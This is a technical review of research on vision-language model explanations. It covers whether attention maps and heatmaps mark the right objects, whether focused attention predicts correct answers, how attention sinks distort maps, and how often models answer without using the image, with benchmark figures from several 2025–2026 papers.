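For the main results, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote 40 distractors for each target: 15 things that look similar to it, 15 that often appear in scenes with it, and 10 broader or narrower terms. The software discarded distractors that were too close to the target, since removing "puppy" from "dog" would leave little to explain.

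Bilgiç and colleagues tested OSP on 4,276 ImageNet photos with outlined objects, using five heatmap methods and three models: CLIP, Google's similar model SigLIP, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. For each photo, they made one map for the correct word and one for a random absent word, then computed a single AUROC over the pixels of both. The score is 100% only if every object pixel in the first map has a higher value than all the background pixels in that map and all the pixels in the second.

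| Heatmap method and model | AUROC without OSP (%) | AUROC with OSP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AttentionCAM (gradient-weighted attention, last layer only), CLIP | 52.7 | 67.7 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, SigLIP | 55.5 | 62.6 |
| Grad-CAM, CLIP | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, CLIP | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| LeGrad (gradients of attention weights, all layers), CLIP | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| Average of all nine combinations tested | 70.7 | 75.5 |

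The methods that did worst without OSP gained the most from it. The gain also depended on the choice of distractors. With ImageNet's own class names as distractors, the average gain was 3.4 points, but three of the nine combinations got worse, including LeGrad on both CLIP and SigLIP. On COCO, which contains everyday scenes with several objects each, using the 80 class names as distractors raised the average from 76.5% to 82.3%.

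The AUROC can rise because maps for present objects improve or because maps for absent ones weaken, and the IoU figures suggest that OSP did more to improve the maps for present objects. With the Gemini list, the average IoU between the correct word's map and the object rose from 48.2% to 51.6%. For absent words it went from 40.1% to 40.3%, so their maps still covered the visible object about as well as before. Bilgiç and colleagues acknowledge that scores for absent words sometimes rise, but emphasize that the gap between correct and absent words widens. They had tuned OSP's settings on 20 images to widen that gap.

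It is also unclear whether the ghost signal is a fault of the heatmap method. CLIP's similarity score is linear in the text vector too, so the score for "sheep" contains 0.6 times the score for "dog", and covering the dog should lower both scores. A map for "sheep" that marks the dog may therefore explain the similarity faithfully, and OSP replaces it with an explanation of a score the model never uses.

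OSP has a reasonable defence. People often want to know why a model preferred "sheep" to "dog", which depends on the difference between the two similarities. In that difference, the "dog" direction has a weight of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and OSP's weight of zero is closer to this than the original 0.6. The defence doesn't apply to distractors from the same scene. If a model recognises cows partly by the grass, and "grass" is on the distractor list for "cow", OSP tends to remove real evidence from the map.

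Bilgiç and colleagues checked whether OSP makes maps less faithful. They used $r$ only to draw the map and ran insertion and deletion tests on CLIP with the original text vector. With OSP, the insertion score minus the deletion score (higher is better) rose from 4.0 to 5.1 points for Grad-CAM and from 0.6 to 2.6 for AttentionCAM, and stayed at 6.6 for LeGrad. On average, the new maps were at least as faithful to the original score. They report no separate figures for absent words, where faithfulness and semantic alignment are most likely to conflict.

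The researchers also showed heatmaps to 200 people and asked which of two objects in a photo the model was focusing on, or whether it was neither. OSP raised participants' accuracy, confidence and trust in the maps. However, the researchers scored an answer as correct if it matched the word they had typed in. If the model had confused the dog with the cat, a faithful map would have led people to an answer scored as wrong. The distractor lists for this study also included the two objects in the photo, information a user would have to supply for a new photo.

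There is little evidence yet for generative VLMs. OSP raised the AUROC from 73.7% to 73.9% on LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, but this test left out the language model that generates the answers.

### The right place and the wrong attribute

Generative VLMs can also be wrong about an object that the heatmap marks correctly. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on spot-the-difference puzzles. They made 3,000 pairs of images from COCO photos by recolouring, removing or moving objects, and human annotators rejected pairs with visible editing errors. Two thousand pairs have one difference and the rest have two to five. The models had to count the differences and describe them. A language prior helps little here because the question doesn't reveal what changed.

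Lv and colleagues describe a failure they call perception-reasoning dissociation, in which attention falls on the right region but the text gives the wrong attribute or denies the change. In one example, the attention maps highlight the food that differs between two pictures, but the model writes that the pictures are identical. These maps would be hits under every location score. A heatmap shows location and strength but cannot show which property of the object mattered, so the maps for "red" and "blue" on the same bus could be identical.

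To look for the source of a word, Lv and colleagues compared attention with the token activation map (TAM), introduced by Yi Li and colleagues in 2025. TAM takes the language model's last-layer vector for each image patch and computes how strongly that vector would predict the word. When a model correctly mentioned a cake, attention and TAM marked the same place. When a model described a "purple" bus that wasn't there, attention was broad and the TAM for "purple" was scattered. Lv and colleagues conclude that such words come from the language prior.

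A disagreement between the two maps might make a useful warning sign, but the evidence consists of example figures. Lv and colleagues don't report how often attention is right while the text is wrong. Their six benchmark scores grade only what the model writes:

| Score on pairs with several differences (%) | GLM-4.5V | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-VL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices a difference | 92.5 | 82.0 | 62.8 |
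| Names the right kind of change (F1) | 69.4 | 59.7 | 57.1 |
| Names the right object (F1) | 69.6 | 55.6 | 22.8 |
| Described differences that are real | 58.3 | 39.3 | 25.6 |

F1 combines the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of true changes it finds. GPT-4o judged whether each described difference was real. DeepSeek-VL2 is the clearest case of partial understanding because it was much better at naming the kind of change than at naming the object.

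Lv and colleagues call the gap between the first and last rows "seeing but lying", which seems too strong. Every pair in this set differs, so a model that always reported a difference would score 100% in the first row without using the images. (The appendix gives another formula for this score, based on the number of differences, but the published figures don't fit it.) A model could also attend to the right region and simply make a mistake, such as detecting the bus but getting its colour wrong.

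Their proposed fix comes closer to a causal test. One step covers the region where attention and TAM agree, runs the model again and boosts the words whose scores fell. The full procedure, which also adjusts the model's attention and internal layers, raised the share of real differences in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions from 29.5% to 33.7%.

### Candidate scores

No measure of semantic misalignment is generally accepted. Researchers proposed several in 2025 and 2026, but many of them are still location scores. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (Chen, Tan and Shen, 2026) begins with a clear semantic failure, a map for "duck neck" that marks the wing. But its scores include the share of the map's total value that lies inside the correct part and the distance from that part to the map's nearest peak. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses the share inside a box as a training reward and treats a high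 share as a sign of faithful reasoning. For the confused model in the table above, the unfaithful map on the dog would earn the higher reward.

Chen and colleagues also show that a generative VLM's map for a word is hard to score because the map can change with the words before it, even on the same image. They therefore put the word in the prompt and draw the map from there. On photos of objects with labelled parts, still only 9.7% of the map fell inside the correct part, up from 8.3% for the better version of TAM. This map also explains how the model processed the prompt, which may differ from how it produced its answer.

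The term "semantic misalignment" can cause confusion. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) compares the objects named in a model's output with the objects in the scene, and doesn't score heatmaps.

Tests with absent objects, like that of Bilgiç and colleagues, measure something about meaning, but they assume that the correct map for an absent word is blank. A model may respond to a dog when the caption says "wolf", so a faithful map would not be blank. And if the software rescales each map so that its highest value is 1, no map can be blank.

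Another approach is to swap a word in the caption and see whether the map moves. MedCLIP's nearly identical maps for different diseases would fail such a test. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała et al., 2026) swaps "left" and "right" in a caption for a breast image and concludes from sample maps that BiomedCLIP can tell the sides apart, but it gives no score for this. If the map moves, the text affects it, but it may mark the wrong place both before and after the swap.

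*Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) gives every word in a caption an attribution score and flags words below a threshold as mismatched with the image. Some of its test captions have one object deliberately swapped for a wrong one, so the right answer is known. This tests the word scores cleanly, but it doesn't check which image region produced the low score.

Attributes allow a stricter test of location when the scene has several objects. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) compares CLIP's heatmaps for phrases such as "red object", "rubber object" and "left object" with the outline of the matching object. A heatmap scores lower if it highlights an object without that attribute. Colour words scored best, which the paper takes as evidence that CLIP encodes colour better than other attributes, but the scores can't rule out that the heatmap method simply works better for colour. The test also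 wouldn't catch a wrong colour for the only bus in a picture.

A single heatmap for a whole caption can't show which word goes with which object. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, therefore score pairs of tokens. They hide random sets of words and patches, record CLIP's similarity each time and fit the formula

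$$\hat\nu(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij},$$

where $M$ is the set of visible tokens. The term $e_{ij}$ is the extra similarity when tokens $i$ and $j$ are visible together, beyond what each adds alone. For "dog" and a patch of the dog it should be positive. Baniecki and colleagues extend the pointing game to these pairs, so that each word in a caption has to match its own object. Their approach is costly: 196 patches and 30 text tokens already give 25,425 pairs.

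In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) also attribute CLIP's score to pairs of words and image regions. They find that how well CLIP matches the two varies widely by type of object, which suggests that at least some misaligned maps reflect the model's own weaknesses.

Tokens aren't always meaningful units, though. BiomedCLIP splits "saddle embolus", a blood clot across a fork in the lung's main artery, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Rymarski and colleagues group such pieces into phrases before they fit the formula. On short captions, the grouped explanations scored 0.79 in combined insertion and deletion tests, against 0.73 for the raw fragments, though the spread within each group was far larger than this difference. On captions of more than 30 words, the raw fragments did slightly better. Rymarski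 and colleagues suggest that the fragments track the model's scattered response to background noise, which the phrases smooth over. If so, grouping the fragments makes the explanation more meaningful to a doctor but less faithful to the model.

Two further scores, both for function words, come from Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) in *WISH*, a paper mainly about how to choose attention heads for heatmaps. Function words include the articles in "A woman leads a horse". The model writes the second "a" before "horse", and Wahba and colleagues ask whether the map for that "a" already marks the horse.

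Function-word perturbation (FWP) tests this by removing parts of the image. It takes the map for the second "a", replaces the highest-ranked cells with a plain colour, and records the drop in the log-probability of "horse". It then does the same with the map for the first "A", which introduces the woman. FWP is the first drop minus the second, or minus the average drop if there are several other function words. If the drops are 0.9 and 0.3, FWP is 0.6. A method that produces the same map for every word scores zero, however well that map covers the objects.

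Function-word segmentation (FWS) makes the same comparison with outlines. It measures how much the map for "a" overlaps the horse, then subtracts the map's average overlap with the other objects the caption introduces. The overlap measure is a version of IoU that uses the map's values directly instead of applying a cut-off to them.

Wahba and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on six generative VLMs, using 2,984 nouns from captions that introduce at least two objects. Average FWP was positive for every method, ranging from 0.12 to 0.52. At 0.52, removing the article's own region cut the noun's probability by an extra factor of about 1.7. FWS ranged from 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, so the maps favoured the right object only slightly.

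Comparing a word's own object with the others in the caption improves on plain IoU, and FWP also takes the model's output into account. But FWP can be low either because the maps are poor or because the model hardly needs the image to predict the noun. FWS still measures only location, so it would again be high for the good-looking map from the confused model. Neither metric can detect a wrong attribute on the right object, and both need captions with several objects.

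Researchers disagree about what a good map for the word "a" looks like. TAM assumes that function words have no visual evidence behind them, and its score penalises maps for such words that highlight parts of the image. A map for "a" that marks the horse would lose points under TAM's score but gain them under Wahba and colleagues' score.

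## Whether focused attention means a correct answer

A heatmap with one tight red spot looks more trustworthy than one with colour scattered over the whole image. A monitoring program could use the same cue, for example by sending an answer to a person for checking when the model's attention is diffuse. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumed link between focused attention and reliability the Attention-Confidence Assumption, and tests it on three generative VLMs: LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters), Qwen2-VL (7 billion) and PaliGemma (3 billion). A companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), reports the same main results, some in more detail, so it isn't an independent replication.

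If focused attention does not mean a correct answer, attention maps could still be faithful, since a faithful map of a wrong answer can be sharp. But users would lose a common reason for trusting the answers that come with the maps.

### Measuring the shape of attention

The researchers' software, the VLM Reliability Probe, records how much attention the answer's tokens pay to each image patch. It averages these weights over heads and answer tokens in each layer and rescales them to add up to one, which gives every patch $s$ a weight $m_s$. Two numbers then describe the shape of the map. One is the spatial entropy:

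$$H_s = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

Entropy is zero if a single patch gets all the attention. If ten patches share it equally, the entropy is 2.30, and if all 576 of LLaVA's patches do, it is 6.36. The other number is the cluster count $C_k$. The software keeps the most attended patches that together hold 30% of the attention, counts the separate regions they form on the grid, and subtracts one, so a count of zero means a single focus.

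Mann and colleagues compared the cluster count and entropy with correctness on 3,090 items. Of these, 1,000 were yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photo, taken from a version of the POPE benchmark designed to provoke false answers. Another 2,000 asked about counts and spatial relations, and 90 were open-ended. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the cluster count (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024).

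The shape of attention predicted correctness no better on POPE alone, with AUROCs between 0.501 and 0.505 on the three models. There is therefore no sign that pooling such different questions hid a relationship in that benchmark. Classifiers trained to predict correctness from eleven features of the attention maps reached 52% to 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The one hint of a signal came from PaliGemma, where the best combination of attention features explained 8% of the variation in correctness, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28.

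But neither entropy nor the cluster count measures where the attention falls, so a tight spot on the dog gets the same score as an equally tight spot on a lamp post. The results are good evidence that sharp attention is not a sign of a correct answer, but they don't show whether attention on the right object is.

A larger classifier did receive the locations. It used a small neural network to process LLaVA's attention to all 576 patches in all 32 layers, which is 18,432 numbers per question. Its AUROC on POPE was 0.725, which may be an underestimate because 1,000 questions are few for training and testing a network with so many inputs. Attention does carry some information about whether an answer is correct, but in a pattern across layers that nobody could see in a heatmap.

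Other signals predicted correctness better than attention did. A classifier that used the hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next, had an AUROC of 0.956 on LLaVA, 0.971 on Qwen2-VL and 0.738 on PaliGemma. Asking the model the same question ten times and measuring how often its answers agreed gave an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81. Mann and colleagues recommend using such signals instead of heatmaps to judge whether to trust an answer. However, a simple linear classifier on LLaVA's last hidden state reached only 0.620, so the advantage over attention depends on how the classifier is built. A hidden-state score can also warn a user that an answer is probably wrong, but it doesn't show which part of the image misled the model.

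### Attention can matter and still not predict correctness

The same researchers found that the attended patches matter for the answers. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on LLaVA and 11.3 on PaliGemma. They give no figure for Qwen2-VL.

They also report no control that masked a random 30% of patches, though they did run a random control in a different experiment, where they switched off individual neurons. Hiding almost a third of any photo should lower accuracy somewhat, so it is unclear how much of the drop depends on which patches were hidden.

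Two other papers include the missing control. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) masked regions of large photos for questions about a small detail. *AnswerMap* (2026) used the attention of Qwen3-VL-4B's best layer to choose an eighth of the image, deleted it, and counted how many correct answers changed.

| Test | Most attended regions removed | Random regions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Small details in large photos (V*): accuracy lost | 47.3 points | 6.1 points |
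| Text in photos (TextVQA): correct answers changed | 18.8% | 8.2% |
| Everyday scenes (GQA): correct answers changed | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The first row is the most impressive result and the least typical, because that model has a component trained to find the relevant region. In the last row, deleting random regions did slightly more damage than deleting the attended ones. Training generally seems to affect how much the answer depends on the attended regions. In *NAS-PO* (2026), removing the most attended 15% of patches changed the answer more often than removing the least attended 15%. The difference was 13 percentage points for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 31 points for one whose training also shaped its attention.

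According to the summary in *AnswerMap*, Song and colleagues found in September 2026 that the faithfulness of attention varies by input, even for one model, and that often no single attended region is necessary. Duplicate evidence or a strong language prior could explain this.

Even if the attended patches account for most of the drop Mann and colleagues measured, the correlation between sharp attention and correct answers could still be zero. For example, suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, with sharp attention on 60 and diffuse attention on 40. If it gets 42 of the 60 and 28 of the 40 right, its accuracy is 70% in both groups, so sharpness doesn't predict accuracy. If the model has to guess when the attended patches are covered, accuracy falls to 50% in both groups. The two results can differ because masking compares answers with and without the attended evidence, while the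 correlation compares answers given with sharp and diffuse attention.

An error can also arise after attention has copied information from the patches to the position where the model writes its answer, because other parts of the network then turn that information into a word. Mann and colleagues followed this process with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate hidden states to show what word the model would produce at each layer. In LLaVA, right and wrong answers began to separate around layer 21 of 32. At the layer where they differed most, 82% of the growth in the correct word's lead came from MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. A mistake made in an MLP may not show up on the attention map. In one photo of three baseball players, the attention formed three clusters, yet LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 92%.

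Mann and colleagues add a more specific explanation, symbolic detachment. LLaVA's attention sharpens at layer 2 and then hardly changes for about 28 layers, so the map may be out of date by the time the model selects a word. This can't be the general reason why sharpness fails as a signal, because they report that PaliGemma doesn't show the pattern, and the shape of its attention was just as uninformative on POPE.

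### Attention sinks and the image border

Much of the attention in a VLM goes to patches irrelevant to the question. In 2025, Seil Kang and colleagues described visual sink tokens, which attract high attention because of their internal properties rather than their relevance to the text.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied what causes visual sinks in ten VLMs from four families. Language models usually also have a text sink, often the first token, which draws a lot of attention whatever the input. Zhang and colleagues found that visual sinks are image tokens whose keys (their rows of $K$ in the attention formula) resemble the text sink's key, so they attract the same attention. When they reduced this resemblance to the level of a typical image token, the attention went back to the text sink and the model's answers stayed the same.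 A heatmap that shows a visual sink in red is therefore not a faithful explanation of the model's answer.

Sinks have a large effect on heatmaps. Across the six models in *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026), sinks received 4.5 to 7.3 bits more attention than the median image token, or roughly 20 to 160 times as much. On COCO photos, when the peak of the average attention map missed the object, it landed on a sink 90% to 100% of the time. For gradient-weighted attention, 71% to 98% of misses landed on sinks. Masking the sinks raised the hit rate of average attention by 13 to 50 percentage points.

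Sinks also cast doubt on the measures in the VLM Reliability Probe. If one sink takes half of the attention to the image, the software keeps only that sink, because it keeps only the patches that hold the top 30%. The cluster count is then zero whether the rest of the attention is on the dog or spread across the photo. Neither paper by Mann and colleagues mentions removing sinks. Sharpness might predict correctness better without them, but nobody has reported testing this on these three models.

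In one of Mann and colleagues' examples, PaliGemma was shown a dog wearing a red collar on a surfboard and wrongly answered "No" to the question "Is the dog wearing a collar?" They still describe its attention as excellent, with a single focus and an entropy of 0.321. An entropy that low means one patch holds at least 90% of the attention. The model could be focusing closely on the relevant part of the dog, but a strong attention sink would produce the same entropy.

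Attention also favours the edge of the image. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) ran four recent VLMs on 1,800 image-question pairs and averaged the attention over all layers and heads. They report enrichment, which is a region's share of the attention divided by its share of the patches. A value of 1 means the region gets attention in proportion to its size. For comparison, they calculated the same figure for boxes people drew around the evidence.

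| | Outermost ring of patches | All other patches | Highest single patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64 (top left corner) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29 (bottom left corner) |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79 (top right corner) |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86 (top right corner) |
| Human boxes | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87 (not on the border) |

The bias is moderate across the ring as a whole. The figures for Qwen3-VL imply that the ring made up about 29% of the patches and got about 34% of the attention. The bias is stronger in the corners, where people rarely mark any evidence.

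Attention at the border seems to be more of a problem for people who read the heatmap than for the model's answers. Berger and colleagues rewarded a model during training for attention to a fixed rectangle in the centre. Its average score on 25 benchmarks was 63.4, against 63.5 for the same training without a reward for attention. Rewarding attention to the objects that the model mentions in its reasoning raised the score to 64.3.

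### Attention on the right region, with the wrong answer

The best evidence in favour of attention maps comes from *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026). The paper compared attention with boxes that people had drawn around the evidence for each answer. This comparison measures whether the attention is in the right place, which entropy does not. In the deeper layers, patches inside the boxes got much more attention than patches outside, even when the model answered incorrectly.

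Each layer's AUROC measures how well its attention separates patches with evidence from patches without. On 100 questions about text in photos, the average over all layers was 0.840 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.801 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.654 for Gemma-3-4B. The best tenth of the layers reached 0.921, 0.891 and 0.803. "Deep" is a loose description of these layers, since LLaVA's best were layers 14 to 19 of 32.

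These high scores are compatible with the finding that attention peaks on sinks. Suppose an image has 576 patches, 20 of which contain the evidence, and that three sinks get the most attention, followed by the 20 evidence patches and then the other 553. The AUROC is 0.995, because only the three sinks outrank the evidence. But the reddest point on the heatmap is a sink, so the map fails the pointing game. Liu and colleagues also found such isolated peaks. When a patch's attention is more than ten times that of every neighbour, their software replaces it with the neighbours' average.

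They then used the cleaned and smoothed map $\tilde e$, with values from 0 to 1, to darken the rest of the image $I$ before asking the question again:

$$\hat I = \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde e\big)\, I, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

Patches with the most attention keep their brightness, and patches with none lose half of it. On four sets of questions about text in photos, documents, receipts and infographics, this dimming raised the share of exactly correct answers for all eight models tested. The average gain was 5.67 percentage points, and the largest was 11.1 points, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which went from 38.5% to 49.6%.

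Darkening the rest of the image should not have helped a model that could not read the evidence, so the gain supports the view that models underuse information they have already located. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 ran out of memory during attention extraction and instead received images highlighted using Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention. The largest gain therefore measures how much one model benefits from another model's attention map. The four Qwen and Gemma models gained 5.5 points on average.

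The second prompt also differed in telling the model to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. That instruction alone could help on tests that accept only an exact match. A separate prompt that only asked the model to attend to the visual evidence made little difference, but it didn't contain that instruction. Liu and colleagues also report no test with randomly placed highlights. However, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 71.0% when they skipped the selection of layers, which suggests that the placement of the highlights accounts for at least part of the benefit.

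Liu and colleagues agree with Mann and colleagues that a good-looking map doesn't mean a correct answer. If attention favours the evidence in right and wrong answers alike, a map that highlights the evidence is little reassurance. A map that highlights something else might still be a useful warning. In the spot-the-difference puzzles of Lv and colleagues, the model made some errors with almost no attention on the part of the image that had changed, apparently by guessing. Among 100 of LLaVA's errors on POPE, Mann and colleagues found attention tightly focused on the relevant object in only about 15%. They don't report the same figure for correct answers, so there is no way to tell whether attention in the wrong place makes an error more likely.

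## When the model answers without using the image

If a model's answer doesn't depend on the image, as when it answers "Yes" to every question, the only faithful heatmap is a blank one. To find out how often models come close to ignoring the image, researchers change it and record whether the output changes.

### Blurring the region in question

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurs only the part of the image that the question is about. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", the software picks out the word "spoon", an object detector draws a box around the likeliest spoon, and a second program traces its outline. The software blurs that area, runs the model again and compares the two probability distributions over the next word:

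$$\mathrm{VSI}(x, q) = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\, f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $x_\sigma$ the image with the blurred region. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero if they are identical. Zhang calls the result the Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) and counts an output as insensitive if the index is below 0.05. An output can therefore change somewhat and still count as insensitive. For example, if the probability of "Yes" on a yes-or-no question falls from 90% to 78%, the VSI is just under 0.05.

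Zhang tested six open VLMs on three benchmarks: POPE, MMVP (basic visual features that CLIP-style encoders often miss) and HallusionBench (charts, diagrams and illusions). Between 40% and 97% of outputs were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark.

The models' vision encoders did register the blur. Zhang trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell blurred images from clean ones using the output of each model's vision encoder. On 83 images where Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive, the probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' most likely next word changed on only 2% to 11% of the same images. Zhang uses the term Visual Insensitivity Gap for this difference between what the encoder registers and what the model writes.

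The probes detect whether an object is blurred, though, not whether it is still recognizable. A noticeably blurred spoon can still be obviously a spoon, in which case the model should keep its answer. POPE also asks about objects that aren't in the photo. The detector boxed something for more than 97% of POPE questions, so when the object was absent, it must often have boxed something else. Blurring that other object is no reason for the model to change a correct "No".

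An unchanged answer may also reflect redundant evidence elsewhere in the image, such as a second spoon. Zhang's control suggests that this is common. On 200 questions put to Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the relevant region left 41.5% of the outputs unchanged, but blurring the whole image left only 6.0% unchanged. At least 85% of the outputs unchanged by the regional blur therefore changed when the whole image was blurred. The range of 40% to 97% shows how often the model could answer the same way without the expected region, and it could do so much less often without the whole image. Most of these answers can still have a faithful heatmap, but it may have to mark something other than the object in the question.

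Low sensitivity to the image also doesn't consistently predict wrong answers. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of questions wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP the pattern reversed, and the model got 15.0% of the least sensitive questions wrong and 25.0% of the most sensitive.

### Blurring the whole image in steps

If a model's answer stays the same when the whole image is blurred, a visual detail such as a second spoon can't explain it. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) applied seven increasing levels of blur to the images of twelve question-answering benchmarks. The strongest blur hides the outlines of objects. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every level, because a single guess on a yes-or-no question matches the original answer half the time. Averaged over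 the benchmarks, 32% of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B were unchanged, as were 29% from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48% from a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model.

On RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels, about half of the answers stayed the same after the blur. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, while the unchanged answers were 93.3% accurate, necessarily the same as before the blur. Their accuracy shows that the benchmark gives full credit for answers that didn't need the lost detail.

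A default answer could produce almost the same numbers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half of them about objects that are present, gets 93% of each half right on sharp photos, and says "No" whenever it can't make anything out. After the strongest blur, it says "No" 1,000 times. Its accuracy is 50%, half of its answers are unchanged, and 93% of those are correct. Yet the model used the photo for all of its original answers. The rule about consecutive levels does little to prevent this mistake, because a default answer stays the same from one level to the next.

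Blur also leaves colours and the rough layout of a scene, which may be enough for some questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and add a control with no image, which removes any redundant visual evidence. The three models still gave 44% to 47% of their original answers. Their accuracy was 34% to 38% without the images and 55% to 68% with them. Some of the matching answers must be guesses or defaults, so the control doesn't show that the models ignored the image in the other condition.

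A more convincing test by the same team edits pictures so that the correct answer changes. It uses 197 pairs of pictures, such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs, with the same question about the number of legs. The old answer is wrong for the edited picture, so redundant evidence can't justify it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly on 138 of the normal pictures and gave the same count for 131 of those 138 after they were edited.

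Zhou and colleagues also trained probes to read the count from the language model's layers, which is more relevant than detecting blur. When the model answered with the familiar count, the probes gave the correct count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion one. Checking many layers makes an accidental hit more likely, but the result suggests that the information often reached the language model and then had too little influence on the answer. The pictures were designed to contradict what people expect and what models have learned, so the models should fail less often on ordinary photos.

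Less unusual edits also leave many answers unchanged. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object in a generated image with a different one and asked models whether the original object was there. Qwen3-VL-4B still answered "Yes" 27% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5-7B 63% of the time.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five were VLMs, two were language models that received only the question, and one was an image-only classifier built on RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on X-rays.

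For the 1,852 questions about whether a finding is present, the team replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. In one test the new X-ray had the same label for the finding, and in the other it had the opposite label. If an answer depends on the finding, it should stay the same after the first swap and change after the second. The table covers answers that were correct on the original X-ray.

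| Correct answers that changed (%) | New X-ray, same label | New X-ray, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 17.7 | 59.5 |

LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "Yes" to every question. When the X-ray was swapped for another, Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the label changed, so they hardly depended on the finding. The other three VLMs used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the new X-ray had the opposite label.

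Opposite-label swaps address the redundancy objection better than blurring does, because the whole X-ray comes from someone else and no second copy of the original evidence remains. Some labels may be wrong, since software extracted them from radiology reports. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. The RAD-DINO classifier receives only the image, yet it kept 40.5% of its correct answers after an opposite-label swap because it got the new X-ray wrong. For Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen, the unchanged answers are probably a mixture of such mistakes and answers based on the question. Only LLaVA-Med clearly ignored the image, since its answer never changed.

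Removing the X-ray affected the models very differently. Gemma refused to answer any question about a finding, while MedGemma kept 42.4% of its correct answers, Qwen 64.3% and Mistral 86.0%. Given random noise or a photo of a cat instead, Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen said "No" every time they gave an answer. A default like this could explain the RePOPE figures.

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as evidence in 452 cases. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen, while blacking out an area of the same size in a far corner changed 3.0% to 9.8%. Two radiologists read 100 of the cases under the same conditions and were told to judge from the rest of the image if the evidence they needed was hidden. One changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. Experts can often answer without the marked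 region, either because there is evidence elsewhere or because the wrong region was marked. When two radiologists rated 120 of the marked regions, one judged that 58 covered the finding's main location and the other judged that 47 did. Hiding one region therefore can't show that a model ignores the X-ray, because radiologists often keep their answers too.

Accuracy alone wouldn't have exposed the problem. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med at 47.9% and Mistral at 46.6%. On the 452 cases where the finding was present, it scored 91.8%. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that LLaVA-RAD is similarly independent of the image, with answers that match its text-only answers 99.1% of the time.

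Commercial models can do well without images too. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Guessing among a few options would account for part of that accuracy. But the models also often described the missing images in detail, so a written explanation can have as little to do with the image as a heatmap can.

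### How a tiny effect becomes a vivid map

The rescaling that makes a small share of attention look vivid does the same for other attribution scores, even if the image had almost no effect on the answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives two common formulas for it. One sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the highest score. The other stretches the scores $f$ to fill the range from 0 to 1:

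$$s = \frac{f - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

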